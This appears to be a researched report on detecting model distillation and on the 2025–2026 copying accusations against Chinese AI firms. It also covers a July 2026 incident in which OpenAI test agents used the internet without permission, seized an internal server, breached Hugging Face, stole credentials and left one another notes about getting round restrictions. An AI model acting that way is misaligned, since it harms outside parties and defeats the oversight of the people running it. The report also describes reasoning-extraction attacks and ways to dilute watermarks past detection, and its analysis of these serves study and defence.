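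Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of distilled models give a wrong name for themselves at least once, and 50 per cent of other models do. A distilled model is then only 1.6 times as likely as another model to do this, so seeing it would raise a 30 per cent suspicion of distillation to about 41 per cent. Nearly always answering "Claude" is stronger evidence, but *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* still treats contaminated training data as a possible explanation for reports that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did so.

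A model that names its real developer may still have been trained on a rival's output, because the developer can search the training data for the rival's name and replace it. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT's output, but *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer.

A developer can remove traces of another model's name more easily than traces of its writing style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested three methods of guessing a text's author, and all three attributed text from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both released in mid-2026, almost entirely to Claude. One method used the Claude model Fable 5.2, which had information about the same developers' earlier models, so its mistakes suggest that the new releases no longer sounded like them. A sudden change is better evidence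 of training on Claude's text than resemblance alone, because AI text has accumulated on the web gradually and is less likely to cause an abrupt shift. But it doesn't show how the developer got the text. The developer could have bought it, found it in a public dataset, or taken it from another model that had learned from Claude.

### Measuring what changed between versions

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, also look for change, but they measure probabilities instead of style. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate how probable the suspect finds each answer. They then subtract how probable an earlier model from the same developer finds it:

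score = average log-probability under the suspect − average log-probability under the earlier model

The subtraction removes the advantage of answers that any model would find easy to predict. The most likely teacher is the model whose answers gained most.

The researchers distilled 19 small models from three known teachers and tested whether the method could identify each model's teacher from four candidates. It did so nearly every time. Without the subtraction, the suspect model's probabilities alone did worse than guessing for two of the three teachers. The method also correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven public models whose developers had openly used its answers.

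Choosing the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether there was a teacher at all. The researchers set a threshold for that decision that was right 86 per cent of the time on their own models but only 54 per cent of the time on the public models, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 93 per cent when they set the threshold using other models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but in a real dispute the accuser may have no such examples for the suspected teacher. When the researchers set the threshold without examples from the true teacher and then removed that teacher from the list of candidates, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

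The method also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero. American developers generally hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so outsiders can't get the full text. The method also needs the suspect model's probabilities, which paid services may not provide.

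Rawat and colleagues tried the method on models with disputed or unknown teachers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top of the possible teachers for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers call these findings preliminary because many of the candidates may have learned from one another. OpenAI employs one of the researchers and helped fund the work, but the team also tested OpenAI's own GPT-OSS models, with unclear results.

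Unusual typographical characters are another clue to copying from o1, which uses them more often than most models do. Models that the researchers had trained on o1's answers scored 0.057 to 0.073 on a measure of preference for these characters, while the highest-scoring unrelated model scored 0.037. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.937, more than ten times as high as the models known to have learned from o1. This result is hard to interpret, and it may partly reflect the much older DeepSeek model used for comparison.

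Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained one set of models on the teacher model's reasoning and another without it to see what each kind should look like. Their test detected every distilled model at a 2 per cent false-positive rate, but they tried it with only one teacher model and one family of student models.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by marking its model's text in advance. A model usually has several plausible choices for the next token. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but the provider can measure over a long text. Another model trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the pattern.

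In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a more sensitive way to find it. They take a small, unrelated model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's text more probable. They repeat this for text the teacher produced with its real key and with 999 previously unused decoy keys. After removing the changes that ordinary models have in common, they rank the keys by how closely each key's changes match the suspect's. If the suspect has no connection with the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

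The researchers, who work at Meta, tested 1,200 small distilled models and detected 79 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the older method. With a type of watermark that is harder to detect, the new method caught 45 per cent and the older one 1.3 per cent. Because a random key decides the result, two models that share only ordinary training data don't produce false positives more often than chance.

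A distiller can still avoid detection. With the harder watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training text was marked, but it detected more than 90 per cent of the student models when the share reached 75 per cent. Further training on other reasoning text also reduced detection to about chance, even with the easier watermark. The tester also has to guess the right subject, because students distilled on mathematics showed almost no sign of the watermark when they wrote code or ordinary conversation.

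The watermark shows that a student model learned from the provider's text, but not that its developer broke the provider's terms, because customers may publish watermarked answers that the developer then collects from the web. The 10 per cent result suggests that a small amount of such text wouldn't trigger the test, at least for models like these.

According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic complained of in February came earlier, so watermarks can't be used to test those claims. The main evidence for them is the account and traffic records that Anthropic holds.

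### Marking weights before a theft

Ordinary text watermarks don't help against someone who steals the weights. The provider's software adds the watermark as the model chooses each token, and *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) points out that a thief can run the model with different software. A forensic watermark is a secret pattern in the weights themselves, so an owner who gets hold of a suspect's weights can check them for the pattern.

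Marking a model doesn't prevent theft, but it can help to show where a model came from. Brown and colleagues, who calculated how compression could speed up a theft, consider it a particularly attractive defence because it is effective and cheap. *WoE Wrote It?* places its mark in parts of the model that only some text activates, so the owner can look for the mark in the suspect model's writing without access to the stolen weights.

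An owner can also put a slightly different mark in each recipient's copy. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that several organisations train together, and could nearly always identify whose copy had leaked. The marks typically reduced the model's performance by no more than 1 to 2 per cent. A company like Mistral, which gave its model to early customers, could use such marks to find out which customer's copy had reached the public. It would still need other evidence to show which employee leaked it, or to rule out theft by an intruder.

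When a test uses a secret key, outsiders may suspect that the company chose the key after seeing the suspect model. If the test has a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate and the company tries 1,000 keys, about one will match by chance even if the model was not copied. The company can avoid this suspicion by depositing a sealed record of the key with an independent body before the dispute begins, and letting that body run the test.

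### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of both models | One model started from the other's weights, or both from a common ancestor | Misses distillation; shuffled units defeat the basic version |
| Spread of weights by layer (Yoon and colleagues) | Weights of both models | Similar patterns that may indicate copying | Similar training methods may look like copying |
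| Matching answers (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from both models and from controls | The suspect is unusually close to the alleged parent | Shared training data or poor controls look like copying |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Parent's training data in order; suspect's probabilities or many answers | The suspect derives from a particular training run | Misses some heavily altered copies |
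| Knowledge of unpublished data, as with Llama3-V | Suspect's answers; proof that the data was private | The suspect's developer had the data or a model trained on it | The data may have leaked separately |
| The name a model gives itself | Suspect's answers | Its training text probably included that name | AI text from the web looks like distillation |
| Writing style | Text from the suspect and possible teachers | The suspect writes like another model | The text may have come from the web or another model |
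| Change since an earlier version (Rawat and colleagues) | Suspect's probabilities, an earlier model and the teacher's reasoning | The likeliest teacher on a list | Fails without the reasoning; may accuse the wrong model if the true teacher isn't listed |
| Text watermark (Chang and colleagues) | Provider's key and watermarked text; suspect's answers | The suspect learned from the provider's text | Misses diluted text and models with enough further training |
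| Forensic watermark in the weights | Owner's key; suspect's weights or, for some marks, its answers | The suspect contains the owner's weights, sometimes from a particular recipient's copy | Useless unless the owner added it before the theft; a copyist may remove it |

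## What supports the 2025–2026 accusations that Chinese developers copied US models?

Provenance tests work badly on distilled models, so the accusations that Chinese developers trained on American models' answers rest mainly on account and traffic records, which the American companies hold. Most of the accusations combine three claims: that the querying took place, that a particular firm directed it, and that it explains why the firm's models are good. The public evidence is good for the first claim, mixed for the second and poor for the third.

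### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in late January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivalled OpenAI's best at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish the evidence. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation that month.

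Three American developers raised the issue again in February 2026. On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. In it, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and about "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also alleged in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Google reported the same month that somebody had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its reasoning. Google named no company, but Wildeford counts its report among the evidence against Chinese developers.

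Anthropic published its post on 23 February. Of the 16 million exchanges it counted, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent, but because DeepSeek is the best known of the three in the West, anyone who read only the headlines could easily have assumed its share was the largest.

In a 23 April memorandum, the White House's science office then accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale copying, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 5 June a presidential memorandum required agencies to work with companies against distillation, Caixin Global (2026) reports. On 10 June Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to senators, which the press reported on 24 June. Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts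 over six weeks, according to CyberScoop. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology for its new model, Kimi K3.

Three more accusations came in September. On the 8th, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory naming six firms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, accuses seven firms and gives much larger totals than before. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for part of the attempt.

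| Accusation | Firms blamed | Scale | Evidence shown | Evidence withheld | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Not given | None in detail | Logs, accounts, dates | Unknown |
| OpenAI's memo, 12 February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Description of methods | Logs, accounts | Unknown; OpenAI had raised the matter privately a year earlier |
| Google, February 2026 | None named | Over 100,000 prompts | Description of the attempt | Who sent the prompts | Unknown |
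| Anthropic, 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | Totals for each firm, kinds of request, general grounds for attribution | Logs, addresses, dates | Unknown |
| Anthropic's letter, 10 June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, about 25,000 accounts | Totals | Logs, addresses | 14 days from letter to press reports |
| White House, July 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | A statement about Kimi K3 | Logs, sources | Under eight weeks, if Moonshot copied Claude Fable 5 |
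| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | "Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" | Models queried, rough dates, routes used | Logs, sources, exchange counts for each firm | About 21 months from the earliest querying |
| Anthropic's report, September 2026 | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | About 190 million exchanges for the first five | Totals and periods, methods, some account numbers | Logs, addresses | One to two months for Alibaba; about five for Xiaomi |
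| OpenAI, 30 September 2026 | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July | Dates, counts, method | All evidence for the attribution | 64 days from disruption; 91 from first activity |

The lags in the table start from different points, because the accusers gave different dates or none.

### Did the querying happen?

The reported traffic almost certainly occurred. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep separate logs, and all three have reported the same kind of traffic. Just Security reasonably treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's February post on this point, though Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers and both companies have similar interests. Writing-style tests that linked Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude also provide some support for the accusations that doesn't rely on the companies'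 logs.

Some of the totals are less impressive when divided by the number of accounts. Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba come to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 27 a day over six weeks. A programmer using an AI coding tool can produce that many, because the tool sends the model a new request at each step of a task. An average account in that campaign would not have looked suspicious on its own, so Anthropic's case depends on showing that the accounts acted together.

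Anthropic's September figures are harder to explain as ordinary use. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, the accounts averaged about one request every 100 seconds, day and night. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, a daily average more than five times the total it had attributed to DeepSeek in its February post. Either DeepSeek was querying far more or Anthropic had become better at detecting it.

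The July campaign that OpenAI reported was much smaller. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. OpenAI was more worried about what the prompts extracted than about how many there were.

Some of this traffic may not have been distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so an engineer there who only wants help with a program also has to use a reseller or a false account, which breaks Anthropic's rules but doesn't copy its model. Some of the accused firms' use was like this. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal programming, and Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build the infrastructure for developing its own models. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's total for Alibaba includes that work.

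Developers also run standard tests on rivals' models to compare them with their own. Fifteen tests of 1,000 questions, each run ten times, would produce 150,000 exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. But Anthropic described prompts that asked Claude to reason step by step and to answer political questions in ways Chinese censors would accept. Both kinds of response would be useful for training a model, and neither is obviously needed to compare test scores.

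### Who was behind the accounts?

Anthropic said in February that it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could inspect it, because a reseller's customers would rarely match a rival's senior staff by chance.

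The published case against MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans, but a plan with several dates gives several chances of a match. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, though ordinary customers also hurry to try new models. The request for answers that would satisfy censors suggests a Chinese chatbot developer, but it is weak evidence that the developer was DeepSeek, because every such developer needs those answers.

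Resellers make attribution harder. When Anthropic closed one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic had to divide the traffic among the three firms, and a mistake could have counted one firm's requests toward another's total. A firm can also obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations bought from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries.

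A few researchers could have sent 150,000 requests without their managers' approval, but this is hard to believe of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba. At an assumed two cents each, those would cost about $3 million, more than most employees could spend unnoticed. Anthropic says resellers often pay with stolen cards or credentials, so Alibaba may have paid much less, but somebody still had to store and process the answers.

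One of Anthropic's September claims would be much better evidence of who was responsible, and outsiders might be able to check it. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. It said Moonshot had passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is right, the traffic came through the firms' own services, and no one else could have sent it in their name.

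Moonshot and DeepSeek have both published the weights of many of their models. A customer who saved answers from the period could compare them with the published model's output, and a close match with Claude would be hard for either firm to explain. Some customers reach these models through other companies' routing services, so a router could in principle have substituted Claude. But a dishonest router would have more reason to substitute a cheaper model than a more expensive one.

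OpenAI's attribution to Moonshot has the least support. Its post cited no technical evidence, and the company told Johnson's publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity was related. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which makes it very likely that the method worked. Their report doesn't help identify who used the method in July, and if anything it shows that people with no connection to Moonshot could find it.

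Some indirect support comes from Anthropic, which earlier in September had accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar technique on Claude. If Anthropic was right, Moonshot is a plausible suspect in OpenAI's case too, but so is DeepSeek.

### How independent is the government's advisory?

In their account of the six firms, the agencies give no source for their claims about the querying. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so they might have seen the campaigns from the Chinese side. An advisory based on such intelligence would be the best corroboration available, because it wouldn't depend on the American developers' logs.

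Much of the detail looks like company data. For example, the agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly queried, and the obvious source for this would be their developers' logs. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation.

But the agencies did more than repeat what Anthropic had published. They accused StepFun, which is not among the seven firms in Anthropic's report, and did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime, which are. They also said Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's account is more flattering to Fable: it described campaigns aimed at its Opus models and said Z.ai had given up on Fable because of its safeguards. Since the advisory covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the agencies may have combined private reports from several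 companies, added their own intelligence, or both.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek used the twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain some of the entries, but three of the listed models came out after the period the advisory gives: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on.

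Someone may have merged lists covering different periods. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked each entry carefully, but they are weak evidence that the agencies invented the querying.

The agencies also state that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. An American developer would be unlikely to learn this from its logs. The agencies may have had intelligence about it, or they may have assumed that Beijing knows what its leading AI firms do, and readers can't tell which. The advisory shows that officials with access to secret information found the accusations credible. This lends the accusations some support, but readers can't treat it as independent confirmation without knowing the agencies' sources.

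### How much did the answers help?

The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' work. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak, since a firm may send millions of queries because the answers are cheap, even if they improve its models only a little.

Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February would have contained about 150 million tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many.

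This comparison understates how useful the answers might be, because the later stages of training use far fewer examples and choose them more carefully. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, to make several smaller models much better at mathematics and programming. Even 150,000 good examples could therefore have some effect, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could have a large one. Even at 50 exchanges per completed task, they would amount to about 3 million tasks.

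The volume shows only what was possible, and opinions about the actual effect differ widely. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. CNAS is more worried, though its argument is more a prediction than a measurement of existing models. It argues that each generation of American models lets Chinese developers lock in further gains, and that these gains will matter more as AI begins to speed up AI research.

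At the other extreme, according to MindStudio, a software company's blog, training on another model's answers transfers mostly style and tone. That may be true of short final answers, but DeepSeek's smaller models show that answers with detailed reasoning can transfer more than that, and the accused firms were apparently trying to get such reasoning.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American developers' own industry body, takes the more moderate view that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copyist obtains and partly on the computing power available to train it. This fits Anthropic's argument that distillers still need advanced chips. It also means that stolen answers alone can't explain a model's abilities, since two firms with the same answers could end up with very different models.

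The White House has suggested that the copies may not be as good as they look. In a memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation lets foreign firms release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This doesn't contradict the agencies' claim, because a firm could rely heavily on distillation and still produce a model that does better in tests than in real work. But if the copies do fall short in real work, the copying would be a smaller threat than the word "core" suggests.

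Anthropic could run a proper experiment by comparing the same student model trained with and without Claude's answers. It wrote in September that its own research had found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the accused firms had collected, but it gave no figures. The size of the gain would depend on the student's initial ability, because a weak model can learn much more from Claude than one that is already close to it.

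The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the White House made its accusation in July, so Moonshot had less than eight weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Developers of large models usually spend months on the main stage of training. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers only near the end, although it could have used older Claude models much earlier. Moonshot said, in results quoted by CyberScoop, that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. One would expect that gap if K3 had learned from better models, but also if Moonshot were an honest competitor a few months behind.

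### Replies, and the charge of a double standard

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September, the day after it came out. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. The accusers agree with that description of distillation, so it doesn't address their complaint about false accounts.

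DeepSeek's explanation for R1, given in 2025, is that the web pages it trained on contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately train on those answers. This could explain why a DeepSeek model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, but not the accounts that Anthropic says it traced to DeepSeek's researchers. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Mahmood pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. External data can come from many places, so the paper does not amount to an admission of copying.

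Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before the site published its July article. A company facing possible US penalties has good legal reasons to stay silent, whether or not it is guilty.

Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard, because they trained their own models on books, articles and websites without asking the writers. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over this. Fortune (2026) placed Anthropic's complaint within a long dispute over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". The objection is a fair reply to companies that call distillation theft and ask the government to protect them from it, but it has no bearing on whether the querying happened. It would also be stronger if the Chinese firms had bought the answers openly, since opening thousands of accounts with false names and stolen cards is different from reading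 public web pages.

American companies are divided. On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. Caixin Global reports that they urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection, and preferred narrow legal and commercial remedies to broad restrictions. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict, and in August Meta released an open model and drew attention to its own use of distillation.

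Legal obstacles may explain why the accusers have gone to Congress rather than to court. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case. The accusers might still be able to sue for breach of contract, but the accounts were in false names and a judgment would be hard to enforce in China. Lobbying also lets the accusers avoid handing over their logs. In a lawsuit, the accused firms could have demanded those records and challenged them, which would have been the best available test of the attributions.

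### The timing of the accusations

The February accusations came while Washington was debating how far to restrict chip sales to China. In its post, Anthropic argued for export controls and said that people who didn't know about the distillation were wrongly taking Chinese progress as evidence that the controls had failed. Anthropic clearly wanted to influence the debate, and had supported the controls for years, but this doesn't establish that it chose 23 February for that purpose.

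OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make its accusation in February. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favours a hard line on China, notes that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. An accusation just before the launch might lower customers' opinion of the model.

The February cluster may also have a more ordinary cause. American developers share information about distillation, so they may have recognised the same campaigns together or agreed to raise the problem at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum published its own paper on distillation that month.

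The three agencies published their advisory before planned talks between the United States and China, where the US could have used it as leverage. But the presidential memorandum of 5 June had required agencies to work with companies on the problem, and three months is a short time for three agencies to investigate and agree on a text. In July the White House made its accusation soon after Kimi K3 appeared, when it would attract the most attention, but also when outsiders could first examine the model.

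Anthropic suggested that Xiaomi may have launched a model with a free trial, and then extended the trial, to collect users' conversations and replay them through Claude. It based this partly on timing, because most of the querying began just as the trial was ending. Companies often offer free trials to attract customers, so the dates are weak evidence of what Xiaomi intended.

OpenAI's delay is the easiest to examine because the company gave dates. It stopped the campaign on 28 July and published 64 days later. It may have waited partly because the flaw was not yet fixed. The outside researchers reported a similar flaw in August, so OpenAI's models were probably still vulnerable after July. OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

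In November, before its models were fully protected, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, with results from its internal tests. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and 0.2 per cent of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have decided that it could publish once it had fixed the bug used in July, even though other methods still worked.

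If OpenAI wanted to influence policy, it passed up a good opportunity in July. Huang's letter appeared on 24 July, one of the two days on which OpenAI counted the 16,000 prompts. A fresh example of large-scale extraction would have been useful in the argument that followed, but OpenAI published nothing for two months. When it did, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the accusation alongside a warning from Anthropic about the hacking ability of Z.ai's newest model. A company waiting for a favourable moment might have chosen that week, but so might one that had just finished its repairs. The date of the repair would help to decide between these explanations, because a fix in late September would account for nearly all of the delay, while one in early August would leave most of it unexplained.

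## How was OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach checked?

OpenAI's account of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach was easier to check than its January 2025 accusation of distillation against DeepSeek. OpenAI did not publish its evidence against DeepSeek, so outsiders could check very little. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was admitting responsibility rather than accusing a rival, and Hugging Face had publicly described the attack before either company knew who was behind it. Some people still suspected that OpenAI had staged the breach to advertise its models.

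### The order of events

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of their actions and told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off.

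The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an earlier version that two OpenAI employees presented on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission | 26 August |
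| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal server; they let the test continue | 26 August |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the server | 5 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | By 25 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, culprit unknown | Same day |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected | 5 August |
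| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 5 August |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident | 5 August |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Same day |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline | Same day |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | Same day |

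Press accounts disagreed about when the intrusion began. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) said that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, dated the intrusion to 11 to 13 July in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's report supports Wolf's dates, because it records data first leaving a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. The agents were already on the internet on 9 July, which probably explains Fortune's date.

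Accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. Reuters put this at around 20 July, while OpenAI's report mentions the customer inquiry of 17 July. Both can be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own part in the breach. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. OpenAI's later documents confirmed most of the story, including the claim that agents had left notes about getting round the company's restrictions.

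OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was the source of the breach. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's online account, and they contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These matches between the two companies' records are much better evidence of who was responsible than the office hours and lunch breaks that Anthropic cited in its espionage case.

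### Ten days or one?

The dates suggest that OpenAI was slow to notice the breach but admitted it soon after noticing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, could instead give the impression that OpenAI knew what had happened and kept quiet.

| Starting point | Date | Days until OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins | 11 July | 10 |
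| Intrusion ends | 13 July | 8 |
| Hugging Face's notice | 16 July | 5 |
| Alert at OpenAI | 19 July | 2 |
| OpenAI connects the alert with the breach | 20 July | 1 |

The ten-day lag is strong evidence about OpenAI's monitoring but very weak evidence about its honesty. OpenAI says it had not noticed the activity that led it to discover the breach for eight of those days. Hugging Face and Reuters' sources support the later part of this account, but only OpenAI's internal records could show that nobody there made the connection before 20 July.

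The announcement came at a commercially useful time for OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, on 9 July and was preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public. But OpenAI had little control over the date. Hugging Face had already published its notice and gone to the police, and from 20 July it knew who was responsible. If OpenAI had waited, Hugging Face or a reporter would probably have named it first.

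OpenAI was much slower to disclose the earlier warnings. The public learned of the server takeover 31 days after staff discovered it, and of the 27 June alert after 60 days. In May, agents had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July breach, but Hugging Face might have wanted to know about it.

OpenAI promptly told one outside company, reporting a flaw on 6 July to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the software on the compromised server. It restarted its hacking tests the next day. The technical report says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not at that point appreciate the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Some staff had seen those messages by 27 June, so the date OpenAI knew depends on whose knowledge counts. No reporting rule clearly required OpenAI to publish any of this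 sooner.

### Could OpenAI have staged the breach?

Within days, people were asking whether the breach was a stunt. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether the incident was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Willison had been puzzled that OpenAI failed to notice what was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that some people who follow the industry wondered whether OpenAI had staged the attack, and that there was no evidence it had.

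Others dismissed the idea. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton called it "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, hacked a partner and failed to notice for days. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and thought that obviously no company would promote a product by admitting that it sometimes "commits multiple felonies".

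Miles has a point, but it isn't conclusive, because AI companies sometimes benefit from making their products sound dangerous. Evidence outside OpenAI's control is more useful.

The most important evidence is Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. To take part in a hoax, Hugging Face would have had to lie to its customers and the police. It also told users to replace their access credentials and review their accounts, which would have been a lot of trouble to cause them just to promote another company. In the notice, Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted public one, and did not mention OpenAI as a suspect.

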